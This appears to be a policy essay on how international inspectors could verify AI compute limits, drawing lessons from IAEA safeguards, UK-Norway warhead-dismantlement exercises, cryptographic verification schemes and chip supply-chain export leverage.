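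The war resumed in February 2026, and an interim accord in June led to a dispute over whether inspectors would have access. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans for it. Two days later Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said the accord gave his inspectors access. He first wanted to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). In October he took the matter to the Security Council (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*). In the quarter before the IAEA Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only one site, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the meeting that the IAEA had lacked continuity of knowledge for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at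 IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

The IAEA is missing information about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it is at 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. The IAEA also doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is at Isfahan. Iran first told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors had to cancel their visit because the airstrikes began the day they were due to go.

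Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Even a government with nothing to hide might hesitate to confirm where its most valuable material is to inspectors whose reports could reach the military threatening to attack it, though the argument is also convenient for a government that is hiding something.

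The same dispute could arise over AI. Data centres are large, fragile and easy to bomb, and inspection reports would reveal which ones matter most. An agreement should therefore specify what happens to inspections if one party threatens another. It might, for example, let inspectors from uninvolved countries stay but withhold their detailed findings for a time.

### Inspecting the powers that have the technology

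The IAEA does most of its work in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, as Iraq and Iran had. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require safeguards in its five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The biggest difference with AI is that inspectors from non-frontier states would have to enter the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse them, and check technology that their own countries don't have.

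Each of the five nuclear powers has a voluntary agreement giving the IAEA limited access, partly because other countries had worried that safeguards would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Each lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA picks some of them. In 2024, according to JAEA's table, the IAEA applied safeguards at ten facilities in the five countries combined, out of more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide.

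For those ten, the IAEA concluded that the material had stayed in peaceful use or that the state had withdrawn it from safeguards as its agreement allows. A nuclear power can therefore take material out and still comply fully, without anyone learning anything about its weapons. The agreements weren't designed to limit any state's arsenal and haven't done so, but they have had some practical value. For instance, the IAEA has worked at a Russian-supplied centrifuge enrichment plant in China, which sets a precedent for foreign inspectors at a sensitive Chinese site.

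A voluntary agreement on AI could easily turn out the same way. An American company might let inspectors into a data centre that answers customer-service questions, and they would truthfully report that nothing dangerous had been trained there. The agreement would be of little use unless it covered every site above a certain size, let the inspectors choose among them, and prevented the state from withdrawing a site they had chosen.

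The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent. It has the same rules for all its members, and its inspectors, who come from many countries, watched the United States destroy its declared stockpile until the work ended in July 2023. But even a powerful country that accepts inspectors may reserve the right to limit them. Congress had passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

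The United States and China might accept AI inspectors if each wanted badly enough to see inside the other's data centres. Neither has much reason to accept them just because Norway or Kenya asks.

### The same steps at a data centre

If inspectors did get in, they could copy a good deal of the nuclear routine.

| Nuclear safeguards | At a data centre | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| The state declares its material and plants | The state declares sites, chips by serial number, owners, tenants and the work done; it reports new sites when it approves them | The state often doesn't know what a tenant computes |
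| Inspectors balance the accounts | Chips at the last count, plus deliveries, minus removals | A chip can break the rules without leaving its rack |
| Seals and cameras preserve earlier findings | Seals on racks, stored chips and network cables; cameras at the loading doors | An intact seal doesn't show what the chip has computed |
| Laboratories analyse dust | Inspectors pick pieces of declared work at random and run them again | A finished computation leaves no dust, only whatever records the operator kept |

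Chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium, because they come in whole numbers, which rules out measuring error, and have serial numbers that an inspector can read. But operators regularly scrap broken chips. If 2% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips failed each year, about 400,000 would be written off as scrap. If 80,000 of those were actually working H100s that the operator had hidden, they could complete a training run at the compute cap within a year. The IAEA faces the same problem with nuclear waste, which a cheat can overstate to make the accounts balance. Inspectors would have to watch the broken chips being crushed, or at least collect the remains.

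Seals would be most useful on network cables. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, which takes little traffic, but they couldn't efficiently join thousands of others in a training run. An inspector could check the cabling, seal it and come back in six months. Sealing wouldn't work for a data centre permitted to train models, and engineers would have to break the seals for repairs.

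Nothing in a data centre really corresponds to fissile material. An inventory will show that 25 kg of uranium-235 is missing if a state secretly uses it, but it won't show that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original stays where it was. The IAEA can also keep the same threshold for a "significant quantity" of material for decades because physics doesn't change, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a dangerous model needs.

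Losing access would also do more harm in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. If Iran readmits inspectors, they can still look for the uranium and weigh it, even after a year and a half. AI inspectors shut out by a government for 90 days could count the chips when they returned, but they would have to reconstruct three months of computing from records the operator could have edited in the meantime. Some evidence would therefore have to leave the building continuously or be stored in a sealed recorder that the operator can't open. The inspectors would also need a way to read this evidence without learning the company's secrets.

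### How many sites to visit

Inspectors can't go everywhere, so they choose sites at random and rely on the cheat not knowing which ones. Suppose there are 100 declared sites, 3 of them break the rules, and an inspection always finds a violation. With 20 random inspections, the chance of missing all three is:

(80 × 79 × 78) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.51

The inspectors therefore have about a 49% chance of catching at least one violator. If they visit 60 sites, the chance of missing all three is (40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98), or about 6%, so the chance of catching at least one rises to about 94%. A government might risk a 49% chance of detection, particularly if the penalty is mild, but it would have to be desperate to risk a 94% chance.

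The IAEA uses a short formula to go the other way, from the probability it wants to the number of items it must check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of bad ones, and β is the risk the inspectors will accept of missing every bad one. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, β is 0.1, and the formula gives 54 sites out of 100. A 50% chance requires 21 sites and a 20% chance requires 8. The IAEA commonly uses these three levels.

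The result depends heavily on how many sites break the rules. If only one of the 100 does, 20 inspections have a 20% chance of catching it, and the inspectors must visit 90 sites to have a 90% chance. A run at the compute cap could easily be at one very large site, so random sampling is a poor way to look for it. The inspectors should visit every site large enough to reach the cap by itself.

Sampling works much better against a run spread over many small sites to avoid attention, because each site gives inspectors another chance to detect it. Scher and Thiergart worry about data centres with about 5,000 chips each that train a model together. At that size, a 90-day run at the cap would need 64 sites. If those were among 1,000 declared small sites, 36 random inspections would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

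All this assumes that inspectors never miss a violation at a site they visit. If they recognise only half of them, the chance that 60 visits catch at least one of the three violators falls from 94% to about 66%. With today's tools they may recognise fewer than half, so better methods could be worth more than extra visits.

The sums also cover only declared sites. Inspectors could have visited every declared building in Iraq before 1991 and still missed the programme. An AI inspectorate would need some people who never enter a data centre and instead check the declarations against chip deliveries, satellite pictures and tips from employees.

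### Staff, skills and pay

Sixty inspections a year would not require a large organisation. If each one takes six people seven days, including travel, and an inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field, twenty inspections would need 9 inspectors and sixty would need 26. If each inspector also needed two colleagues at headquarters to plan visits, rerun the samples and read the records, sixty inspections would need 78 people in total.

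These visits would take much more time than the IAEA's. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023 on more than 3,000 verification activities, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. That is under five days per activity, compared with 42 for each AI visit in this example. A permanent presence would take far more time. Keeping two inspectors at each of the 20 largest data centres every day of the year would take 14,600 inspector-days, about as many as the IAEA spent worldwide.

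The inspectorate would also need spare inspectors. If China refused a third of the 26, as Iran did with its core group, only 17 could work there. A roster of about 40, from at least a dozen countries, would be safer. The agreement could also limit how many inspectors a state may refuse each year and bar refusals once an inspection has begun.

A team of six might include two data-centre technicians who can identify chips and trace cables, an electrical engineer who can compare the power supply with the declared load, and an auditor who can check what the site buys and scraps. An interviewer should speak the staff's language well enough to notice an evasive answer. In practice, this means native speakers of Mandarin and English who don't come from the countries under inspection, and Singapore could supply both.

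The sixth person is the hardest to find, because he or she must judge whether the records of a large training run are genuine. Most people who can do this learned it at a frontier lab, and those labs pay far more than international organisations do. But the inspectorate might need only ten or fifteen such people, and some would probably accept less money for a few years of unusual work. It would have to stop them from going straight back to a lab whose rivals they had just inspected, and a ban of a year or two is only fair if they are paid during it. Borrowing staff from governments would be cheaper, but when the UN did this for its weapons inspections in Iraq, inspectors were accused of spying for their governments.

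The inspectorate would be inexpensive even with generous pay. If each of the 80 people cost $400,000 a year, including travel and overheads, the total would be $32 million a year. Split among the 26 countries that reportedly joined the September 2026 Call within days of its launch, that is about $1.2 million each.

States without frontier AI labs would benefit from funding an AI inspectorate themselves. The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, about $250 million, and both have increasingly paid late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. An AI inspectorate funded by the same two countries would depend on the governments it was inspecting,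 and either could slow its work by paying late, without refusing any visits.

Non-frontier states could also train the inspectors before there is any agreement. They would need a real data centre, perhaps one with a few thousand older chips, and an operator willing to stage violations there. One team could falsify the scrap records, move some chips to another hall and rewrite a week of logs, and the trainees would have five days to find the changes. These exercises would also measure how many violations an inspection catches, which negotiators can only guess for now.

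## Checking a secret system without learning its secrets

An inspector who can check that a training log is genuine can also learn from it how the lab trains its models. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness needed to prove compliance may leave a state less secure. With AI, the harm can also reach people who have no part in the agreement. If an inspector stole the weights of a model that can break into hospital networks, anyone who obtained them could run the model.

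A model's weights are easier to keep secret than the methods used to train it, because the weights take up far more data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send that out of a building in about 13 minutes, but one limited to a kilobyte a day would need 2.7 million years. A better training method might fit on one page, and an engineer who understands it can still remember it after she leaves the building.

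Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that even joint research on safety could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose national secrets, or let a partner hide a backdoor in shared equipment. They still consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to study together. One precedent they cite is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

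### Norway plays the nuclear power

Nuclear inspectors face a stricter version of the problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries build weapons, and those countries from accepting such help. A Norwegian physicist therefore can't study the inside of a British warhead, even if both governments want her to confirm that Britain is dismantling it. In 2007, Norwegian and British laboratories began looking for ways to confirm dismantlement without that access. According to *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010), this was the first time a nuclear and a non-nuclear state had attempted such research together.

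For their main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power with ten bombs left, and Britain played "Luvania", a non-nuclear state that Torland had invited to watch it dismantle a bomb. The swap helped keep real British secrets out of the exercise and made each team see the problem from the other side. The bomb was a mock-up containing cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, instead of plutonium.

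The Norwegian hosts took away phones and watches, covered sensitive objects, handed out numbered notepads and read the notes afterwards, as the staff of a weapons plant would. The British inspectors put adhesive seals containing glitter on doors and containers. Glitter settles differently every time, so the inspectors could detect a replaced seal by comparing photographs. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal.

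The inspectors also had to confirm that a closed container held plutonium, without learning anything else about it. The two countries had built an information barrier for this purpose. A detector measured the gamma rays coming from the container, and an electronic unit compared their energies with those of the declared material. The unit lit a green lamp if they matched and a red one if they didn't, then deleted the measurements. The inspectors used it four times, and the green lamp lit each time.

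A dishonest host could build a box that always shows green, and a dishonest inspector could build one that secretly keeps the measurements. The partners therefore designed the barrier together, from ordinary commercial parts, and each country built its own prototype. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and could take the old one away to examine. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

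The British team reported high confidence that it had followed the same object throughout, but it could not confirm that the object had started as a bomb of the declared type. A green lamp means that a container holds the right sort of material, but a dummy could contain that material too. The partners called this the initialisation problem and did not solve it. An AI lab could exploit the same weakness by submitting a mediocre model for testing and withholding its best one.

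In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a facility at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Their British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The inspectors received no building plans, could not find out how the containers were made, and left with an incomplete picture of the facility, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The partners concluded that both sides should settle detailed procedures well before a visit, because a host who has to decide on the spot will be extremely cautious.

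In 2012 the team tried the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, and by 2015 it could tell in the laboratory whether plutonium was weapons-grade without revealing the exact composition. But after eight years the partners still described it as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. *The disarmament laboratory* (2019), a critical study from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, found that the barrier had not become central to later research. The study estimated Britain's budget for this kind of research at £2–3 million a year, when the country was planning to spend about £4 billion a year on its nuclear programme.

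The UK-Norway Initiative also distinguished trust between two governments from confidence that they would notice if one of them cheated. They can have either without the other. The hosts and inspectors in Norway became friendlier over the week, which made the work easier, but the partners warned that inspectors can mistake this sort of trust for evidence.

### Larger exercises, and one that failed

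In 2015 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. In 2017 they held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England, where inspectors monitored the withdrawal of mock warheads from service. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen et al., 2019) reports that the multinational inspection team succeeded within the exercise and that both the nuclear and non-nuclear states contributed.

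Outsiders can't judge that success very well, because by 2019 the partners had given only general briefings. *The disarmament laboratory* also noted that they had gone from promising a "model verification protocol" to promising "model verification strategies", and suggested that the two nuclear powers may have been more comfortable with the vaguer wording. The Quad continued, and about 40 people took part in a later exercise at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. They practised monitoring a site continuously to detect secret weapons production, according to Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA, 2024).

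The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, started a much larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in December 2014. By 2024 it included 30 countries and the European Union. According to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024), the partnership's main finding is that a multinational team should be able to monitor the dismantling of a warhead without exposing secrets.

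An exercise France and Germany ran for the partnership in April 2022 showed how easily such an inspection can go wrong. Experts from 11 countries spent a week at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, pretending to dismantle and inspect a warhead. The German Federal Foreign Office and French Foreign Ministry's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes what happened after the mock dismantlement, when the teams were supposed to seal the nuclear material in its container straight away.

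The hosts proposed doing this in another room, and the inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader. Nobody had searched that room for radioactive sources or hiding places. Only one inspector accompanied the open container, and one of the two cameras froze. The device for checking the electronic seal then broke down, and the hosts brought a spare that nobody had authenticated. At the end of the week the inspectors said they could not confirm that all the material was still there.

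The hosts were confident that nobody could have taken any, and they seemed surprised by the verdict. They had apparently been honest but could not prove it. The same could happen at a data centre, where 15 minutes without cameras is long enough to copy a terabyte of weights. An agreement should specify how the parties will repair such a gap, for example by going back to the last sealed stage and repeating the check from there.

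### Sealed computers and mathematical proofs

AI inspectors have one advantage over nuclear inspectors because a computer can examine secret data and report on it without any person seeing the data. The most direct way to do this is confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts what it holds in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also produces a signed statement of which program it is running. A lab could send its model to such a machine, and testers in Nairobi could send their secret questions, after each had checked the statement to confirm that the machine was running the agreed test. The machine would release only the score.

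Both sides then have to trust the company that made the chip, and Chinese officials would have reason to suspect a backdoor in an American-designed chip.

A cryptographic commitment requires less trust. It works like a sealed envelope handed over now and opened later. For example, nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from their fingerprint, but if the lab later reveals the weights, anyone can confirm that they match it. The teams at Jülich used this technique to get photographs out of the restricted area. They computed a fingerprint for each batch of files, read it out to the inspectors' office, and checked it again when the files arrived.

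Commitments also let inspectors check that a lab did the computing it declared. The lab commits to records of all its work, inspectors choose some at random, and a sealed computer reruns that work. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching a lab that misreports one record in a thousand, no matter how many records there are. Repeating the work exactly is difficult, however, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get very slightly different results. Inspectors therefore have to accept small discrepancies, and a clever operator might hide something in them.

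With zero-knowledge proofs, the host would not have to hand over the data at all. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls, one red and one green, and the host claims that they are different colours. The inspector puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and the host says whether the inspector swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the host would have to guess, with an even chance of being right each time but less than one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the inspector can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

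To check a computation this way, mathematicians turn its steps into equations, and the verifier's random challenges replace the swaps. A false claim would almost certainly fail these challenges. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the computation itself, so the method suits small models and short calculations much better than a frontier training run.

### The two parts of the Oxford scheme

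In a 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues combine several of these tools in a two-part scheme. Narrow-purpose devices in ordinary AI data centres would make commitments to the work done there. The parties would also jointly build, maintain and guard a separate data centre. Labs would send it the real data behind selected commitments, and machines there would check the data against the rules and release only the result.

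A recording device does one job, so it is easier to examine than an AI chip, which is among the most complicated objects anyone makes. The device also doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so both sides could supervise its production in an older chip factory.

The *Fingerprinting* paper describes a design for such a device. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and take fingerprints of all the traffic. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, would give the lab an exact copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the lab could check that only fingerprints were leaving. Neither side would need to trust a processor supplied by the other.

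The device would also have to stop the lab from smuggling out results in the exact timing of messages or in little-used parts of their headers. It would even out the timing and replace those header values with random ones. Since neither side would accept random numbers from the other, each would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It would not directly detect forbidden work whose results stayed inside the building. Harack and colleagues think the whole scheme could work within a few years of serious effort, but they do not say how much it would cost to install the network equipment everywhere.

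According to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 overview by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, these tools were still not ready to deploy on 1 December 2026. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen. If he is right, companies that own data centres have a strong commercial reason to help pay for the tools.

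### One check, from submitted model to released answer

Suppose the United States and China agree to hold back any model that scores above 80% on a hacking test, and China wants to check an American model. Under a scheme of the Oxford kind, the check might go like this:

1. Both governments approve the program that will run the test. They limit its output to "above 80%" or "not above 80%".
2. Recording devices in the American company's data centres take a fingerprint of the model running there, and China receives the fingerprint.
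3. Chinese testers write secret hacking tasks and send the company a fingerprint of the file.
4. The company encrypts its weights, the testers encrypt their tasks, and both send the results to the joint data centre.
5. Machines there compute the fingerprints again and stop if either one has changed.
6. The model attempts the tasks on machines with no outside connection, and the program scores it.
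7. The answer leaves through an outlet that both sides monitor. The machines then erase the weights and the tasks.

The company commits to its weights before the testers send their tasks, so it can't train that model to pass them. The recording devices also deal with much of the initialisation problem, because they link the submitted model to one that the company really uses. They can't do this for a model kept in a building without them.

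The testers might also try to cheat, by writing tasks that the model passes only if its designers used a particular technique. Each result would reveal at most one yes-or-no answer about the company's methods. That is far too little to copy a trillion weights, but it could settle a question that a rival lab has been spending millions on. Someone therefore has to read the tasks, but not the company, which could use them to prepare its next model. Harack and colleagues recommend research on ways to show that a secret test measures only what its owner says it does. Until such methods exist, evaluators from Singapore or Canada could read the tasks inside the data centre, under rules like those for the notepads in Norway.

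A harder problem is that the information barrier also hides honest mistakes. When the national safety institutes tested agents together, they read the transcripts and found faulty instructions and software errors that had made the models look less capable. With an information barrier, nobody could read the transcripts, so the testers would have to debug the whole test beforehand on a model with public weights. The approved program would also need a third possible answer, "test invalid".

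### Whose soil and whose hardware

The joint data centre could be small. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 H100 chips, so a few dozen chips would be enough for many tests. Rerunning a thousandth of a training run at the 10²⁷ cap would take about 29,000 chip-days, or 320 chips for 90 days. At $30,000 each, those 320 chips would cost about $10 million. Guards and inspections would probably cost more over time, but many countries could afford to host a site of this size.

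The best argument for putting the verification hardware in a third state is the risk of seizure. If the hardware were in Virginia, American officials could enter the site while a Chinese model was there, and Chinese officials could do the same with an American model in Shanghai. Harack and colleagues point out that the hardware's location affects how each state sees the risk that another will leave the agreement.

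But the weights would have to leave their home country. The American government cut off foreign users of Claude Mythos 5 in June, so it would be very reluctant to let the model itself go to Geneva, even encrypted. The site would also attract every capable intelligence agency, because the best models of both rivals would pass through it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may take a growing interest in data centres as a way to harm a rival. A small host country could provide physical security, but it probably couldn't keep out the best American or Chinese hackers by itself.

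The building could be compromised before it opened. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow because Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure. The embassy did not open until 2000, after American workers had rebuilt the top floors. Baker and colleagues propose visiting the site during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and then using cameras to protect the equipment. The design also matters, and the inspectors in Norway wanted buildings they could walk all the way round, because a mound of earth against a wall can conceal a cavity. Scher and Thiergart advise keeping AI data centres away from military sites, so that close monitoring exposes less.

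Hardware from a neutral country can still be compromised. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments, and from 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and rigged many of the machines. Advanced chips are even harder to check, because nobody can examine an entire finished chip without destroying it. According to a 2026 survey cited in the *Fingerprinting* paper, no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

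Third states could be more useful as examiners than as manufacturers. Each rival could choose devices at random from a batch, send some to a laboratory in, say, Belgium or Japan to be taken apart, and install the rest. Belgium's nuclear research centre has done something similar for nuclear detectors, letting ten teams try their instruments on real nuclear material, with the amount and shielding of their choice (IPNDV, *Results of the SCK CEN exercise for disarmament verification*, 2021). An AI laboratory in a third state could invite American and Chinese engineers to try to break into the same recording device, with a public model standing in for a secret one, as cobalt stood in for plutonium.

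It is doubtful at present that both rivals would accept a third state's building. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they can't belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. A government that had to choose a side would struggle to present itself as a neutral host. Washington and Beijing could still make an exception for a site they both wanted. They would not have to trust the host much if each kept its own guards and instruments inside and no machine could start without both sides' approval.

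With those precautions, however, they could also do without a host. Each could keep a small data centre on its own territory that the other had inspected during construction and monitored ever since, so no model would have to go abroad. That arrangement seems more likely between the two.

A third-state site makes more sense for countries that have no frontier models to offer in exchange. The Netherlands, for example, could run a site where testers from other countries bring secret questions to use on models submitted by companies that signed the Paris Call. It could begin with Mistral and Cohere, which don't need US permission to send their weights abroad.

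## Control of chips, machines and materials as leverage

The Dutch government's control over ASML's exports might give it leverage over AI companies that are unwilling to be tested, because nobody can make the most advanced AI chips without ASML's machines. A Dutch test site for willing companies would not provide that leverage. Other steps in making those chips depend on Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, none of which has a frontier lab. In principle, any of these countries could ask for something in return for its products, such as access for inspectors.

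A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot soon replace. A company with 90% of a market doesn't hold a chokepoint if its rivals could quickly double their output. Rivals in advanced chipmaking can't do this, because a single factory often costs more than $10 billion, according to the Atlas Institute (2025), and they also need experience that they can't buy. ASML took about twenty years to develop machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and are reliable enough for factory use.

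### Who supplies what

The shares in this table are approximate, and most are for 2025.

| Place | What its companies supply | Share | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines, which print the finest patterns on chips (ASML) | 100% | None |
| Netherlands | Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type (ASML) | Over 90% | Mainly Nikon of Japan |
| Germany | Mirrors (Zeiss) and lasers (Trumpf) for EUV machines | 100% | None |
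| Taiwan | Fabrication of the most advanced processors (TSMC) | About 90% | Samsung, Intel |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung) | About 80% | Micron of the United States |
| Japan | Light-sensitive coatings for EUV printing | About 90% | A few American and South Korean makers |
| Japan | Machines that apply and develop the coatings (Tokyo Electron) | About 90% | A few small Asian makers |

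Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the supply chain for AI chips with the nuclear trade. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59.

The frontier states control chokepoints too. American companies design most AI chips, write the software used to design them, and make several machines that every modern chip factory needs. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines at a factory in San Diego. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and nearly all of the world's gallium. Any government in the table that cut off a frontier state could therefore expect to lose access to something it needs.

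### Refusing, setting conditions and keeping records

A supplier's government can block sales, allow them only to buyers who accept checks, or allow them without conditions and track where the products go.

Refusing to sell can enforce a rule or hold back a rival, but it provides the least evidence about what labs are doing. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China. This has slowed Chinese chipmaking without revealing what Chinese labs are training or how they test it.

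Conditions of sale are more useful, and Australia has long attached them to its uranium exports. Buyers must be in countries that have agreed to use the uranium peacefully, keep it under IAEA safeguards, and get Australia's consent before passing it on or enriching it to 20% or more. The United States and China have both signed such agreements, so two nuclear powers have accepted conditions from a country without nuclear weapons. But the conditions apply only to Australian uranium, and China can still use its own uranium for weapons.

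Chips are harder to use as leverage because most suppliers are several contracts removed from the labs. ASML sells machines to TSMC, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Nvidia supplies server builders, a cloud company buys the servers, and a lab rents them. A Dutch condition on ASML's exports would have to pass through all five contracts, and ASML's machines also make chips for phones. Taiwan's government is better placed because it could attach a condition to the export of finished AI processors. The condition would have to be specific. For a compute cap, it might require the buyer to register the chips' serial numbers, install a power meter and let inspectors count the racks.

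Keeping records demands much less of the buyer, and it helps establish how many chips exist, which is the hardest part of a compute cap. Records of production steps closer to the finished chip reveal more. Suppose an EUV machine prints 150 wafers an hour, each wafer needs 14 passes, and a finished wafer yields 45 good processors like the H100. The 320,000 chips needed for a 90-day run at a cap of 10²⁷ operations would come from about 7,100 wafers, which need about 100,000 passes. One machine could do that in four weeks. Chip factories have a few hundred EUV machines, so knowing where they all are would not reveal a missing batch of that size.

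Memory gives a finer measure. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 320,000 of them need 1.6 million stacks. If a chipmaker reported a million finished processors, but the memory companies had delivered enough stacks for 1.3 million, verifiers should ask what happened to the extra stacks. Breakage and spare stock might explain some of the gap. Memory records don't show where the finished chips went, though, because most stacks go to a packaging plant. The companies that assemble servers, many of them Taiwanese, know more about where the chips end up.

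Maintenance also provides information, because ASML's engineers work inside customers' factories and can see roughly how busy the machines are. In China they service the older DUV machines, which Chinese companies use to make their own AI chips. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It would also end one of the few regular chances foreigners get to see inside Chinese chip factories. ASML couldn't freely share what its engineers learn, because its contracts protect customers' secrets and Chinese factories would probably turn the engineers away if they suspected them of reporting to inspectors. An agreement would have to permit ASML to report specific figures.

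Of the three, record-keeping contributes most to verification. Conditions of sale can let the supplier keep track of a product after it leaves the factory. Refusing to sell makes sense mainly as a penalty for a buyer who breaks those conditions, and a supplier who does so stops getting information about the buyer.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal uses all three as leverage. It is modelled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which puts restrictions on exporting nuclear material and equipment to states that haven't met IAEA safeguards. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state unless an international AI agency had found that it followed the agency's safeguards. A state that fell short could regain its supply by complying.

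Belfield sets out four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry.
2. Sellers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder has to answer for a missing chip. Auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, which might confirm a chip's location, limit its connections to other chips, or require several parties' approval to operate it.
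4. Members withhold chips from states outside the agency.

Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry. Five of these six companies are American, so South Korean memory records would be a useful independent check on the reported figures.

One argument for the agreement is that chips go out of date so quickly that a state can't rely on a stockpile. Another is that it would affect few people, since AI chips are less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and efforts to make chips elsewhere, and that it would divide the world into states that are allowed a dangerous technology and states that aren't. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent having to qualify. China might see the agreement as hostile, although, unlike a simple export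 ban, it would give China a way to regain access.

Belfield's plan is a difficult fit for non-frontier states that want checks on American labs, because the United States would be part of it. Belfield expects an agency made up of American allies, probably without China, and relies on American regulators to keep chips from American companies that refuse oversight. That was easier to imagine in September 2024, when an American executive order required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and pre-release access for the government is now voluntary. Under a strict reading of the agreement, the United States might not qualify for Taiwanese chips, but Taiwan seems unlikely to enforce that against the country it counts on to help defend it.

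### An agreement that doesn't wait for the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed that middle powers act without the United States or China. The plan aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht criticises the plan but calls it an "admirably honest" account of what this would take.

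The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU and India together would just about meet both conditions. They would bring ASML and Zeiss but none of the factories that make the best AI chips. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research outside an agreed verification system, members would jointly escalate from tighter export controls to sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation among them. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

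The hope is that each new member increases the disadvantage of staying out, until either superpower could isolate the other by joining and both would prefer a verified limit. The proposal concedes that even complete isolation may not be enough once a superpower believes superintelligence is close.

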